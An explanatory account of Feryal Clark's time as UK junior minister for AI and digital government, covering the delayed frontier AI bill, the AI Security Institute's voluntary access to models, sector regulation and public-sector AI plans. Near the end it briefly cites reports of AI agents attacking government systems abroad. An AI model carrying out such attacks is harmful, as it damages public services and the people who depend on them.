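# Feryal Clark as UK Minister for AI and Digital Government, 2024–2025

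## The post, its powers and the kinds of statement it produced

Feryal Clark is a British Labour politician and the Member of Parliament (MP) for Enfield North, in north London. From July 2024 to September 2025 she was the UK's junior minister for artificial intelligence and digital government in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran AI policy. When she took office, Labour had just won a general election and had promised a law binding the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Her brief included AI regulation, so much of what the government told Parliament about AI in those fourteen months appeared under her name, but it is difficult to tell which of the words are her own.

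Clark came to the job from health and local government. She took a degree in biomedical science and a master's in bioinformatics, the use of computing to analyse biological data, then worked for six years in NHS pathology, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Feryal Clark MP named as junior minister*. Her official biography, *Feryal Clark MP*, says she sat on Hackney council in east London from 2006 and became deputy mayor, responsible for health, social care, leisure and parks. She entered the Commons in December 2019. In opposition she was briefly a whip, then Labour spokesperson on health until November 2023 and on crime reduction until the 2024 election. None of those posts covered technology policy. Her closest involvement with it was about a week in early 2024 on the committee for a surveillance bill.

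Clark was appointed on Tuesday 9 July 2024, though the biography wrongly calls the day a Wednesday. UK Parliament lists her in office from 9 July 2024 to 7 September 2025, and T-VINE, a British Turkish community outlet, reported the announcement late on Tuesday 9 July.

### Brief and rank

The government's page for the post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, lists its responsibilities as AI regulation, AI opportunities, AI transparency and ethics, and the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It also lists cyber security, digital public services, digital identity, the "digital centre of government", the Intellectual Property Office, the Copyright Tribunal and a review of large-scale computing capacity. Clark was also "corporate minister", responsible for the department's own running. CITMA, the trade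 mark attorneys' institute, called the role substantially wider than that of her Conservative predecessor, Viscount Camrose, in *Feryal Clark appointed Minister with responsibility for IP* (2024). Digital government was a large part of the role because the main technology teams of central government had just moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, as UKAuthority reported.

Clark held these responsibilities as a parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest of the three ministerial ranks. Ministers of state rank above that, and a secretary of state, who runs a department and sits in cabinet, ranks highest. The ranks given below come from the government's announcement, *Ministerial Appointments* (2024). The portfolios of Bryant and Baroness Jones come from UKAuthority and from Computer Weekly's *Liz Kendall appointed tech secretary*.

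| Minister | Rank | House | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Kyle | Secretary of state | Commons | The whole department |
| Lord Vallance | Minister of state | Lords | Science |
| Sir Chris Bryant | Minister of state, shared with the culture department | Commons | Data protection, telecoms, digital inclusion, space |
| Feryal Clark | Under-secretary | Commons | AI, digital government, cyber security, intellectual property |
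| Baroness Jones of Whitchurch | Under-secretary, shared with the business department | Lords | Online safety, future digital economy |

A tally of Clark's speeches is a poor guide to what she was in charge of, because ministers also answered on each other's subjects. Vallance and Jones sat in the Lords, so Clark often spoke on their subjects in the Commons. Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Clark* includes her 2025 contributions on animal testing, research into motor neurone disease, a grant of up to £129 million to the drug company BioNTech, and the Online Safety Act. On 25 June 2025 the Conservative MP Sir John Whittingdale asked when the government would bring forward proposals for AI legislation, which was Clark's area. Bryant replied that ministers would introduce proposals as soon as they had them, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Clark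 answered on children's online safety in the same question time.

Her formal powers were modest. The prime minister's *Ministerial Code*, cited here in the edition of October 2025, a month after she left, sets the rules for ministers. The minister in charge of a department is solely accountable to Parliament for its powers and may delegate authority downwards. Junior ministers supervise the day-to-day administration of a defined range of subjects, and the secretary of state settles any dispute between them and the department's most senior official. An under-secretary cannot appoint special advisers, the political aides who do much of a cabinet minister's bargaining, or a parliamentary private secretary, the MP who acts as a minister's link to the back benches. Major questions of policy go to the cabinet or its committees, so Clark could argue for an AI bill inside DSIT but could not decide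 to introduce one.

Some of her work extended beyond the department. In May 2025 she told the Commons that she chaired the AI Ministers group, and she mentioned meetings with ministers from other departments, including environment.

### Collective responsibility

UK ministers defend agreed policy whether they like it or not. According to the Institute for Government's *Collective responsibility*, they may argue freely before a decision if they keep the argument private, but afterwards they must abide by the decision and vote for it, or resign. The privacy rule in the *Ministerial Code* explicitly covers ministers' individual views.

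Under the Code, Cabinet and committee decisions bind every member of the government, but ministers normally announce and explain them as the decision of the minister concerned. A minister who tells the House "I have decided" may therefore be reporting a decision that a committee made without her, so Clark's use of the first person does not prove that she was expressing a personal view.

In practice the convention is looser than this, because only the prime minister enforces it. Theresa May did not discipline Boris Johnson when, as foreign secretary, he published articles at odds with government policy. David Cameron suspended the convention on EU membership for the 2016 referendum. But a foreign secretary with a following of his own can contradict policy in ways that an under-secretary in her first government job probably cannot. Clark publicly agreed with the government's AI policy, as one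 would expect whether she was enthusiastic about it or had lost an argument over it.

### How much room each kind of statement leaves

The longest texts in her name are speeches in debates. A minister replies at the end of a backbench debate, normally from a text that officials have prepared. The *Guide to Parliamentary Work*, a manual for civil servants from the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons, gives the typical length of a reply as about ten minutes, or ten to fifteen for the short debate that closes each day. Other MPs can interrupt, and the minister then has to answer without a script, but even these answers can reveal little about her own views. In an April 2025 debate on the use of dogs in experiments, Clark answered one intervention with "the stats that I have" and promised to get back to the MP on animal testing overall, because her briefing did not cover it.

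Oral questions work similarly, on a smaller scale. Each department answers questions in the Commons about once every five sitting weeks. Officials supply the opening answer, the MP asks a follow-up without notice, and the minister responds using a briefing pack that covers likely follow-ups. These answers reflect the minister herself a little more, mostly in their tone and in what she chooses to stress.

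A written ministerial statement is an announcement that the government publishes in Parliament without debate. If the minister responsible sits in the other House, a colleague may issue the same text in her own House under her own name. The repeated statement is no evidence of what the colleague thinks. Press releases are only slightly better evidence of a minister's views, because press officers usually write the quotation and the minister approves it.

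Interviews leave a minister the most room to speak for herself. In UKTN's *UK AI minister blasts Tories for tech fear mongering* (2025), Clark complained in March 2025 that the Conservatives had "spent far too much time talking about doomsday scenarios" and too little on real uses of AI. She also credited them with founding the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Civil servants must stay politically impartial, so an attack on another party is more likely to come from the minister or her own party than from her officials. It was also a politically safe thing for a Labour minister to say. The remark is good evidence of what she chose to emphasise, but weaker evidence of how she rated the risks.

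Even an interview can repeat the official line almost word for word. *There is a Real Opportunity Now* (Cullen, 2025) quotes Clark in August 2025 on legislation that "will prepare the UK for AI security risks". The month before, the government had replied to a question in the Lords that legislation "would better prepare the UK for AI security risks", as reproduced by Westminster Brief. Clark also talked in the interview about local government, where colleagues had worked through years of budget cuts, and about social workers who spend three or four hours typing up notes that they could dictate to AI. Cullen found her most passionate about the public sector. Her remarks on it draw on her own working life and deserve more weight than the sentence about security risks.

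### One written answer, from question to signature

Written questions far outnumber everything else. In the 2019–21 Parliament, MPs asked an average of over 300 per sitting day, compared with 60 to 80 oral questions, according to the Civil Service blog's *Minding your Ps and Qs* (2021).

On 27 June 2025 an MP asked the secretary of state, Kyle, for "his planned timetable" for publishing the consultation on the AI bill. Such a question goes first to the Commons Table Office, where clerks check it against the rules of the House and pass it to the department. A parliamentary team there finds the right officials. Policy officials draft most answers, with help from lawyers or analysts where the subject needs it, and the Civil Service blog recommends keeping some pre-prepared lines ready. The draft then goes for approval to a minister, who may not be the one the MP addressed. The answer to this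 question came out under Clark's name on 7 July, one working day past the five-day target. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives it in full: "The Government plans to publish a consultation later this year on AI legislation."

The MP asked about Kyle's timetable, officials very probably wrote the reply, and Clark signed it. The reply is one sentence, with "the Government" as its subject. This was usual. When Sir John Hayes, a Conservative backbencher, asked in January 2025 whether Kyle would legislate on AI safety, the reply again came from Clark (UK Parliament, 2025). The reply to his April question about the copyright consultation also came from her (UK Parliament, *Copyright*, 2025).

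Clark's answers sometimes reused stock wording. On 4 July 2025 she answered a question about when the government would respond to its copyright consultation. *Artificial Intelligence: Copyright* (2025), on Parallel Parliament, records her reply that the government was reviewing over 11,500 responses and would publish its own response "in due course". The same day, an MP asked for a summary of the responses. Clark's answer of 14 July, also on Parallel Parliament, opens with the same sentence, word for word, and adds that the government's response will include a summary. The official guide tells civil servants to answer the question asked "rather than rehearsing existing policy lines", which suggests that the habit is not rare.

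Written answers are still useful evidence, because ministers have a duty to give Parliament accurate information and correct mistakes, and those who knowingly mislead it are expected to offer their resignation. The answer of 7 July is strong evidence that the government then planned a consultation before the end of the year. Comparing answers from different dates can also show changes in policy. In October 2024, an MP asked when the consultation would appear, and Clark replied that the government "will establish legislation" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). By the following July, the commitment was to consult. The answers cannot show whether she welcomed that change.

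### The end of the post, and after

Clark last handled Commons business as a minister on 2 September 2025, when she took a set of regulations under the Online Safety Act through committee. Days later the resignation of the deputy prime minister, Angela Rayner, led to a reshuffle, and *Ministerial appointments* (2025) lists Clark among those who left the government. The announcement gave no reasons for anyone's departure. Kyle and Bryant moved to business and trade, Jones also left the government, and only Vallance remained of the department's five ministers of July 2024. Liz Kendall became secretary of state.

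Kanishka Narayan, who had entered Parliament in 2024 after a career that included investment banking and venture capital, took over AI at the same junior rank but with a different brief. By February 2026 he was Minister for AI and Online Safety (Narayan, 2026, *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*). His brief now combined AI with online safety, which Jones had covered, and his title no longer mentioned digital government.

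Andy Burnham became prime minister on 21 July 2026, less than a year after Clark left, and abolished DSIT. Her brief was split up. Science and innovation went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while digital identity and online harms went to the culture department, as Penketh explained for BCS, the computing profession's institute. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government took on overall AI strategy. Narayan became a minister of state in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, whereas Clark had held the lowest ministerial rank. He also attends cabinet, the first AI minister to do so according to The Next Web's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*.

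Clark has not been bound by collective responsibility since September 2025, but she appears not to have used that freedom to criticise the government's AI policy or to defend it in her own words. Westminster Brief's *Feryal Clark* lists her Commons contributions up to May 2026, on subjects including high-street gambling, the Kurds of north-east Syria, immigration reform, community funding and banking hubs. The closest she came to AI in these was a passing mention of new jobs in "tech". Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Clark*, which runs to the end of that month, lists three questions, on hydrogen, dietary fibre and a Chinese fishing ban. Enfield Dispatch's *'Who is our water industry being run for?' asks Enfield MP* (2026) reported that she spoke in a debate on nationalising the water industry in September 2026, after leaking pipes had caused chaos in her borough.

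Her most prominent work since has been on defence. In November 2025 she replaced Nesil Caliskan on the UK delegation to the Nato Parliamentary Assembly, a change the Foreign Office minister Doughty (2025) announced in a written statement, *NATO Parliamentary Assembly*. The assembly has 281 members from the parliaments of Nato states and is institutionally separate from Nato. On 23 November 2026, in Berlin, it elected her one of its five vice-presidents. Her statement on the election, in Enfield Dispatch's *Local MP takes up senior role on international stage* (2026), touches on critical infrastructure and on cyber threats, which had been part of her brief at DSIT, but does not mention AI.

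## The promised law on the most powerful AI models

The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, eight days after Clark took office, said that the government would legislate on the most powerful AI models. *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Kyle, 2024), a written statement of 26 July, said that the law would place requirements on the small number of companies developing such models. It would also put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing, so that an Act of Parliament would set out its existence and duties and no minister could end them by decision alone. The law would "avoid creating new rules for those using AI". A consultation would follow "shortly".

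Kyle said all this would help growth, because developers would know where they stood and the public would trust the technology more. He said the law would focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". He did not define the most powerful models, list what their developers would have to do, or mention penalties. Those were matters for the consultation, so until it appeared people had very little to support or oppose.

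The Institute, set up in 2023, looks for dangerous abilities in models and checks whether their safeguards hold. Companies give it access, often before release, and it tells them about the weaknesses it finds. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described the limits of this arrangement. The Institute is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to a model before release or disclosure of incidents. A company also need not act when the Institute judges a model less safe than the company does.

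Putting the Institute on a statutory footing would not by itself change any of that. It would protect the Institute from ministers, but the Institute would still need legal powers to compel companies. Kyle's statement promised the statutory footing but did not mention powers. The Institute's legal position did not change when it was renamed in February 2025.

### How Clark's wording changed

The table shows the key words from Clark's and Kyle's statements side by side. A dash means that the answer, or the part of the speech about the law, does not mention the point.

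| Date | Duties on developers | The Institute | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 (Kyle) | "requirements" on a small number | "statutory footing" | "shortly" |
| 2 September 2024 | "binding regulations" on a "handful" | – | – |
| Reported 15 October 2024 | legislation, no bill named | apparent retreat from statutory footing | "shortly" |
| 16 October 2024 | "binding regulation" on a "handful" | – | – |
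| 15 January 2025 | "new, binding requirements" on a "handful" | "permanent footing" | – |
| 3 February 2025 | "highly targeted" proposals | – | – |
| 31 March 2025 | an "ambition" to legislate | "supporting and growing" it | "in due course" |
| 7 July 2025 | "AI legislation" | – | "later this year" |
| 18 July 2025 (two answers) | – | – | – |

Clark gave her first speech from the government dispatch box on 2 September, closing a debate on technology in public services. She assured the Conservative MP Saqib Bhatti that a "new AI Bill" would bind the companies developing the most powerful systems. The transcript is in Clark (2024), *Draft Communications Act 2003 (Disclosure of Information) Order 2024*, a collection of her Commons contributions named after a later item. She did not make the promise more firmly in any of the later statements in the table.

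Six weeks later Hersey (2024), in *UK consultation on AI legislation will kick off 'shortly,' minister says*, reported for MLex, a news service on regulation, that a written answer from Clark named no bill and appeared to step back from a statutory footing for the Institute. One omission is weak evidence of a retreat. The next day Clark told the Commons, in words very close to Labour's manifesto, that the government would introduce binding regulation, before the Speaker cut her off to start Prime Minister's Questions. She did not mention the Institute, but the Labour MP Samantha Niblett had asked her about Britain's lead in AI and public trust in it. Her reply shows that the government still promised to bind the companies, but not whether it had changed its plans for the Institute.

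Clark's reply to Sir John Hayes on AI safety, which Parallel Parliament dates to 15 January 2025 (question 22249, or 1753080 in Parliament's database), lends some support to Hersey's reading. She said that the proposals would put the Institute on a "permanent footing". Kyle had promised a statutory footing that would give the Institute a permanent remit, so Clark kept the permanence but left out the reference to statute. This could be loose drafting, since her sentence is about legislative proposals and she may still have had an Act in mind. However, none of her later answers in the table uses the word "statutory".

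The next day Clark answered a broader question about what the government was doing to regulate AI. According to Parallel Parliament, she began this time with existing regulators, who she said were "best placed" to deal with the vast majority of AI systems, and mentioned the handful of companies second. By 3 February she was no longer mentioning that group. An MP had asked how the government would guarantee ethical practices at AI companies, protect workers and ensure accountability. In her reply, also on Parallel Parliament, she again started with existing regulators, then turned to legislative proposals that would let the UK "safely realise the benefits" of the most powerful systems. The proposals would build on the voluntary commitments that companies had made at the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits. The plan itself may not have changed, since "highly targeted" was Kyle's own phrase from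 July, but Clark was now describing the law mainly as a way of getting the benefits of AI.

These comparisons are limited because Clark was answering different questions, and a minister has no duty to set out the whole policy each time. Her answers to MPs who asked directly about the missing point are therefore the most informative. On 25 March an MP asked about the merits of giving the Institute regulatory powers, including oversight of frontier models (the most advanced ones), safety testing and enforcement. Clark replied on 31 March, according to Parallel Parliament, that the government was still refining its proposals and was committed to "supporting and growing" the Institute, but she gave no view on whether it should have those powers.

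On 10 July an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the Institute statutory powers. Kyle was also asked that day to compare regulating AI at the point of use with regulating it at the point of development. Clark answered both questions on 18 July with identical paragraphs. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said that expert regulators should regulate most systems at the point of use. The paragraph does not mention the Institute, a bill or a consultation, so it does not answer the question about the Institute's powers. It at least partly answers the question about use and development, on Parallel Parliament, because it states a preference.

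The government had not dropped the bill by 18 July. Eleven days earlier Clark had promised a consultation before the end of the year, and three days later a colleague told the Lords that the government was preparing one. Throughout her time in the post, the government intended to legislate, but the timetable slipped from "shortly" to "in due course" and then to "later this year". Her answers also stopped describing the law as binding on particular companies and stopped mentioning a statutory footing for the Institute.

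### Regulation at the point of use

Under this approach, each regulator oversees the use of AI in its own field. Health regulators oversee a hospital that uses a model to read scans, and financial regulators oversee a bank that uses the same model to assess loans. This was the department's line rather than Clark's own, and Lord Vallance, the science minister, gave it in nearly the same words on 27 January 2025, according to Parallel Parliament.

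There is a reasonable case for leaving AI to existing regulators. The harm a model can do depends largely on its use, and a medical regulator knows far more about misdiagnosis than a general AI regulator would. Existing regulators also have staff, powers and case law already. A minister told the Lords in November 2025 that they could follow rapid changes in AI and tailor their rules, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In the same exchange, a peer who advises AI businesses blamed the EU's AI Act, which covers all sectors in one law, for a 20% fall in the number of AI companies being formed. He gave no source in the chamber, and the fall could have other causes, but some ministers clearly shared the worry about cost.

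The difficulty is with general models, because no sector regulator oversees their development. A bank's regulator can ask how the bank checks its loan decisions, but it has no reason to ask whether the model's developer tested if the model could help with cyber attacks, or how the developer contains it during training. Someone outside any regulated trade may also misuse the model. If a hospital and a bank use the same model, a flaw in it affects both, but each regulator sees only the effects in its own sector. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in UK arrangements, and several concern the development and release of models: controls on training and on a company's internal use of a model, safety evidence before release, and powers to halt deployment.

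There are also gaps in the regulation of how AI is used. On 21 July 2025 the Conservative peer Lord Holmes raised the example of recruitment, where AI can reject applicants who never learn that it was involved. He said that recruitment had no competent regulator and that these applicants had nowhere to seek redress.

Kyle originally planned to address the problem with general models by leaving most AI to sector regulators and passing a narrow law for the few developers they could not reach. In her answers, Clark always assigned regulators "most" or "the vast majority" of AI, which left room for that law. In January and February 2025 she mentioned both the regulators and the law. In July she mentioned only the regulators, even when an MP had asked specifically about development.

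### The complaint about delay, and the government's defence

Sarah Olney, the Liberal Democrat MP for Richmond Park, made the fullest complaint about this in September 2025, just after Clark left office. In PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025), she wrote that the department had produced no bill or consultation and had repeatedly failed to give concrete answers to written questions. She had asked when Kyle planned to publish a consultation on regulating frontier AI. The reply she quotes gives no date. It says departments are working with regulators and that good regulation can fuel "fast, wide and safe" adoption of AI.

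Olney does not say who signed the reply. The two sentences she quotes are identical to the last two sentences of Clark's answers of 18 July, so the reply probably also went out in Clark's name. If so, the department used one paragraph to answer at least three questions: on a date, on legal powers and on a choice between two kinds of regulation. Olney's charge of evasion is fair on this evidence, though Clark may not have been the one who decided to reuse the paragraph.

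Some of Olney's other evidence is less solid. She dates Kyle's sentence about remaining "committed to bringing forward AI legislation" to 26 July 2024, but it is not in his written statement of that day. She also quotes him, without a date, as saying that Labour would put the voluntary codes on a statutory footing and require frontier laboratories to release their safety data. That is more specific than anything in the July statement or Clark's answers.

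Vallance defended the government in the Lords on 21 July 2025, after Lord Holmes asked when the consultation would appear (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Vallance agreed that the matter was urgent but said that "it would be very wrong to try to rush this". He said Parliament was already dealing with particular harms through the Online Safety Act, a data Act and a policing bill, and the Institute was testing models. The wider law needed "due consideration", he argued, and a rushed consultation would produce a bad law. The Conservative peer Viscount Camrose supported him, noting that over 150 large European businesses had just asked the EU to pause its AI Act. Vallance replied that the EU itself now wanted to change parts of the Act.

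After a year, the consultation had not begun. Bad AI law is hard to undo and the technology was changing quickly, but Vallance's argument better supports a long consultation than a late one, because consulting would have let the government take its time in public.

Vallance's answers suggest that the bill may also have been delayed because its scope was growing, though he did not give this as a reason. He spoke of "a more widespread AI Bill" and of one that "would go across", meaning across sectors. In July 2024 Kyle had promised a highly targeted law that would not regulate users of AI. A broader bill would help to explain why officials were still "refining" it in March 2025, and why Clark had stopped mentioning the handful of companies. This is an inference from a few phrases, and Vallance may only have been speaking loosely.

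The crossbench peer Viscount Colville argued against waiting. He said Google had voluntarily agreed not to release frontier models without a document explaining how they had been tested, but had released Gemini 2.5 without one in March 2025. He asked whether this added to the pressure for a legal requirement. Vallance described the Institute's work with companies but did not answer directly.

### From Clark's departure to December 2026

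The government appears never to have published the consultation that Clark promised for 2025. Westminster Brief records that on 17 November that year the minister answering in the Lords could not confirm the timing of any bill and offered only to keep Parliament informed about "any consultations". A year later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

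By then the pressure to legislate had grown. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, links this to the resignation of a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who said AI companies were failing to act responsibly, and to reports of AI agents attacking government systems abroad. Kanishka Narayan, Clark's successor, wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but named none of them (Narayan, 2026). At the Labour conference soon afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese cites a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law.

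On 12 October, Narayan sounded readier to legislate. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" while not relying on law alone. He recalled that early laws on child labour had achieved little until the state created factory inspectors in 1833. This is a good argument for expertise, but an Act of Parliament created those inspectors and gave them their powers, and the Institute has no such Act. The same day, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess their own risks. He also said that ministers had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to retain the Institute's access to models before release, which they had to negotiate because no law guaranteed it.

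The only legislation so far has come through another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to it on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest purpose, to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the amendment much more broadly. On her account, if an energy company or data centre relied on an AI model, ministers could inspect its developer anywhere in the world, require the developer to test the model and penalise it for refusing. She objected that the government had introduced such broad powers at the last substantive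 stage for amendments.

If Smith is right, the government has sought legal power over some frontier developers as suppliers to essential services, without the AI bill or the consultation that was meant to come first. This seems to fall short of what Kyle promised. The committee's report, agreed three weeks after the amendment appeared, still listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models as one of ten gaps. On 24 November the Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still going through Parliament.

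On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against any frontier AI law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that he also rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. His main reason was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, which foreign companies make. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. Officials similarly feared that the Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. The Institute's dependence on the companies' goodwill had become an argument against legal powers that would have reduced that dependence.

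Smith cites some evidence on the risk to access. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. But the UK had no frontier AI law, and the EU figure was only four percentage points higher despite a far broader law than Kyle ever proposed. These figures cover releases to the market and do not show how companies would treat the Institute if it could compel them. Constantin also reports Byrne's reply to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

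## AI in public services and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

In her speech of 2 September 2024, Clark gave the AI bill one sentence and spent much of the rest arguing, mainly on financial grounds, that the state should use more technology in public services. She spoke of a £22 billion hole in the public finances and taxes at a 70-year high, and said that AI, if used properly, could transform the productivity of "Britain's broken services".

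Her chief example came from Hammersmith Hospital in west London, one of her first visits as a minister. Doctors there were using an AI tool to find signs of heart ageing that people cannot see. The tool was expected to calculate a patient's "heart age" from an MRI scan and identify genes that speed up heart ageing. This could improve the treatment of heart failure, but it is an odd example for an argument about cost, because finding disease earlier can mean treating more people. Clark gave no figure for savings.

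Alison Griffiths, a Conservative MP, asked whether the NHS could save money by doing the basics, such as letting patients book hospital appointments online instead of sending them letters. Clark said Griffiths was "absolutely right". An online booking system hardly needs AI, though it does need hospital computers that can exchange information.

Clark also said a training programme had improved the digital skills of more than 1,300 senior civil servants. Labour had been in office for about eight weeks, so most of the training probably took place under the Conservatives. The government had also launched a digital apprenticeship scheme, TechTrack, and was offering AI training to all civil servants.

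Several MPs had raised digital exclusion, where people cannot easily use online services. Part of Clark's answer was better connections, including over £36 million for 5G projects in ten regions. Better connections do not help people who cannot pass a service's identity checks, however. Clark acknowledged that these checks too often excluded pensioners, students and minors without photo documents, and said the government would soon give them other ways to prove their identity. This would remove one barrier that the technology had created, but people who cannot use the internet at all would still need telephone or in-person services.

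### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published on 13 January 2025, made this case much more fully. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it at Peter Kyle's request. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, endorsed the plan in the government's response and promised to take its recommendations forward.

The plan's 50 recommendations are divided into three parts. The first has 30, covering the computing power, data, skilled people and suitable regulation that AI development needs. The second has 19, on getting the public sector and businesses to use AI. The third has one, on helping British companies compete in the most advanced AI.

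Clark's brief covered AI opportunities in general, so most of the plan concerned her in some way. The sixteen recommendations on the government's own use of AI matched her brief most closely. Clifford's plan calls its method for adopting AI "Scan > Pilot > Scale". Officials first keep track of what AI can do and match it to problems in public services. They then quickly build or buy a prototype, test it and publish the results. If it works, a central team with its own funding helps other organisations adopt it.

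The AI Opportunities Action Plan recommended that the government pay AI specialists at least 75% of the private-sector rate. It also recommended making small sums for pilots easy to get, with checks added only as spending grew. It gave the digital centre of government three months to find quick wins.

The plan's evidence for all this was thin. It said AI assistants could free at most 20% of an employee's time, and gave a wide range, 20–80%, for how much AI could cut the time needed to draft documents in professional services. In schools, it cited a marking tool that was 92% accurate in a pilot on the literacy work of eight- and nine-year-olds. If accuracy has its usual meaning here, the tool was wrong about one time in twelve. Clifford himself wrote that good uses of AI in the public sector were often small and isolated.

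Clifford thought the risks of investing too little in AI were much greater than those of investing too much. Some wording in Clark's later answers on regulation, such as "fast, wide and safe" adoption, echoes the plan.

Clark marked the launch of the AI Opportunities Action Plan by visiting Dawn, a supercomputer at the University of Cambridge. Clifford wanted at least twenty times as much public computing power for AI research by 2030, and Dawn provided part of the existing capacity. A year later the government said it would increase Cambridge's supercomputing capacity sixfold by spring 2026.

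On 24 March 2025 Clark moved a Commons motion to grant BioNTech up to £129 million for medical research, the largest single sum she put before the House, although the subject was in Vallance's brief rather than hers. In return, the government expected the company to invest about £1 billion and create about 460 jobs. That is roughly 13p of public money for each pound of company investment, or £280,000 a job. The cost per job looks high, but research brings other benefits, and the investment and job figures were forecasts.

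### The digital centre of government

In January 2025 the government also published *A blueprint for modern digital government*. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, the Commons committee that examines government spending, describes the reorganisation that went with it. Three teams that had moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT after the election merged under the name of the largest, the Government Digital Service. The Central Digital and Data Office had led the government's digital and data work, the Incubator for AI had looked for uses of AI and piloted them, and the old Government Digital Service had built online products that departments share.

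Under the blueprint, the new service would help departments find money to replace outdated systems, make it easier for them to share data, and create a National Data Library through which people could find and reuse public data. It would also write a framework for buying AI. By 2026 every public body would need a digital leader on its executive committee.

The merger made sense because the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government for Parliament, had found in March 2024 that dividing responsibility for AI between the Cabinet Office and DSIT made delivery riskier. The committee welcomed the change but was "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage over other departments. The arrangement lasted only until DSIT was abolished in July 2026, when AI policy and digital policy went to different departments. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong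 as its digital and data foundations* (2026) warned that this separation would make effective decisions harder.

On 28 January 2025, Clark described her aims for the digital centre in PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025). She said central, local and regional government should work together to digitise government, because almost everyone deals with a council at some point. Her example was Sutton, in south London, where the council puts sensors on vulnerable residents' fridges, kettles and doors. An algorithm looks for changes, such as missed meals, so that care staff can check on the person. Clark called this "a fantastic use case" that could be rolled out across the country. She also thought councils could use something like GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot the government was testing on questions from businesses.

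Clark cited her 15 years in local government, but no evidence that the sensors had kept people safer or reduced the cost of care. The plan she was promoting would have required such evidence before a national roll-out. The article's headline is her complaint about "doomsday scenarios". She repeated it to UKTN in March, so it was evidently a prepared line.

*Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to 'up their game'* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the government expects digital transformation and AI together to save £45 billion a year. That saving will be hard to check without reliable starting costs, and in September 2025 the NAO reported that departments did not understand well enough what their services cost. The NAO's main example, according to PublicTechnology's *Great services drive had limited progress, NAO report finds* (2025), was a three-year programme to improve the 75 most important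 government services, which was meant to identify their costs.

### Old systems and missing staff

The Public Accounts Committee published its report on 26 March 2025, a little over two months after the Action Plan. Much of it concerned outdated computer systems. DSIT calls a system "legacy" if, for example, the supplier no longer supports it, nobody can update it or it has become too risky. By that definition, 28% of central government systems were legacy systems in 2024. The government had promised repair plans for the 72 riskiest, but 21 of them still had no funding.

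Old systems often hold the data that a new AI tool would need, but in forms that it cannot easily use. When the NAO surveyed 87 government bodies, 62% said that access to good data was a barrier to using AI. Some 37% had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. The survey predates the Labour government, so it describes the situation Clark inherited.

The civil service was also short of digital staff, and about half the digital and data jobs it advertised in 2024 went unfilled. A technical architect, who designs computer systems, earned 35% less in the public sector than in the private sector, a difference of about £30,000 a year. Digital and data specialists made up 5.4% of the civil service, compared with 8–12% of the workforce in private companies. The committee had heard earlier plans to solve the shortage and remained sceptical.

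The government replied in June 2025, while Clark was still in office, in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025). It agreed with all 13 of the committee's recommendations and gave each a target date. By May 2026 it had postponed several of these dates, as the table shows. The later dates come from Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), which summarises a letter from Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior official.

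| Promised work | Target set in June 2025 | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the cost of legacy systems, and of leaving them alone | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Track the money for replacing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Explain how the government will buy AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Explain how reforms will close the skills gap | March 2026 | Done on 11 May |
| Guidance on reporting digital and AI progress in annual reports | June 2026 | December 2026 |

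Mian attributed the first delay to the time needed to find enough staff and money, and said the new dates were more realistic. The second delay is perhaps the most serious, because DSIT had told the committee that departments too often spent money meant for legacy systems on other things, and tracking the money was meant to stop this.

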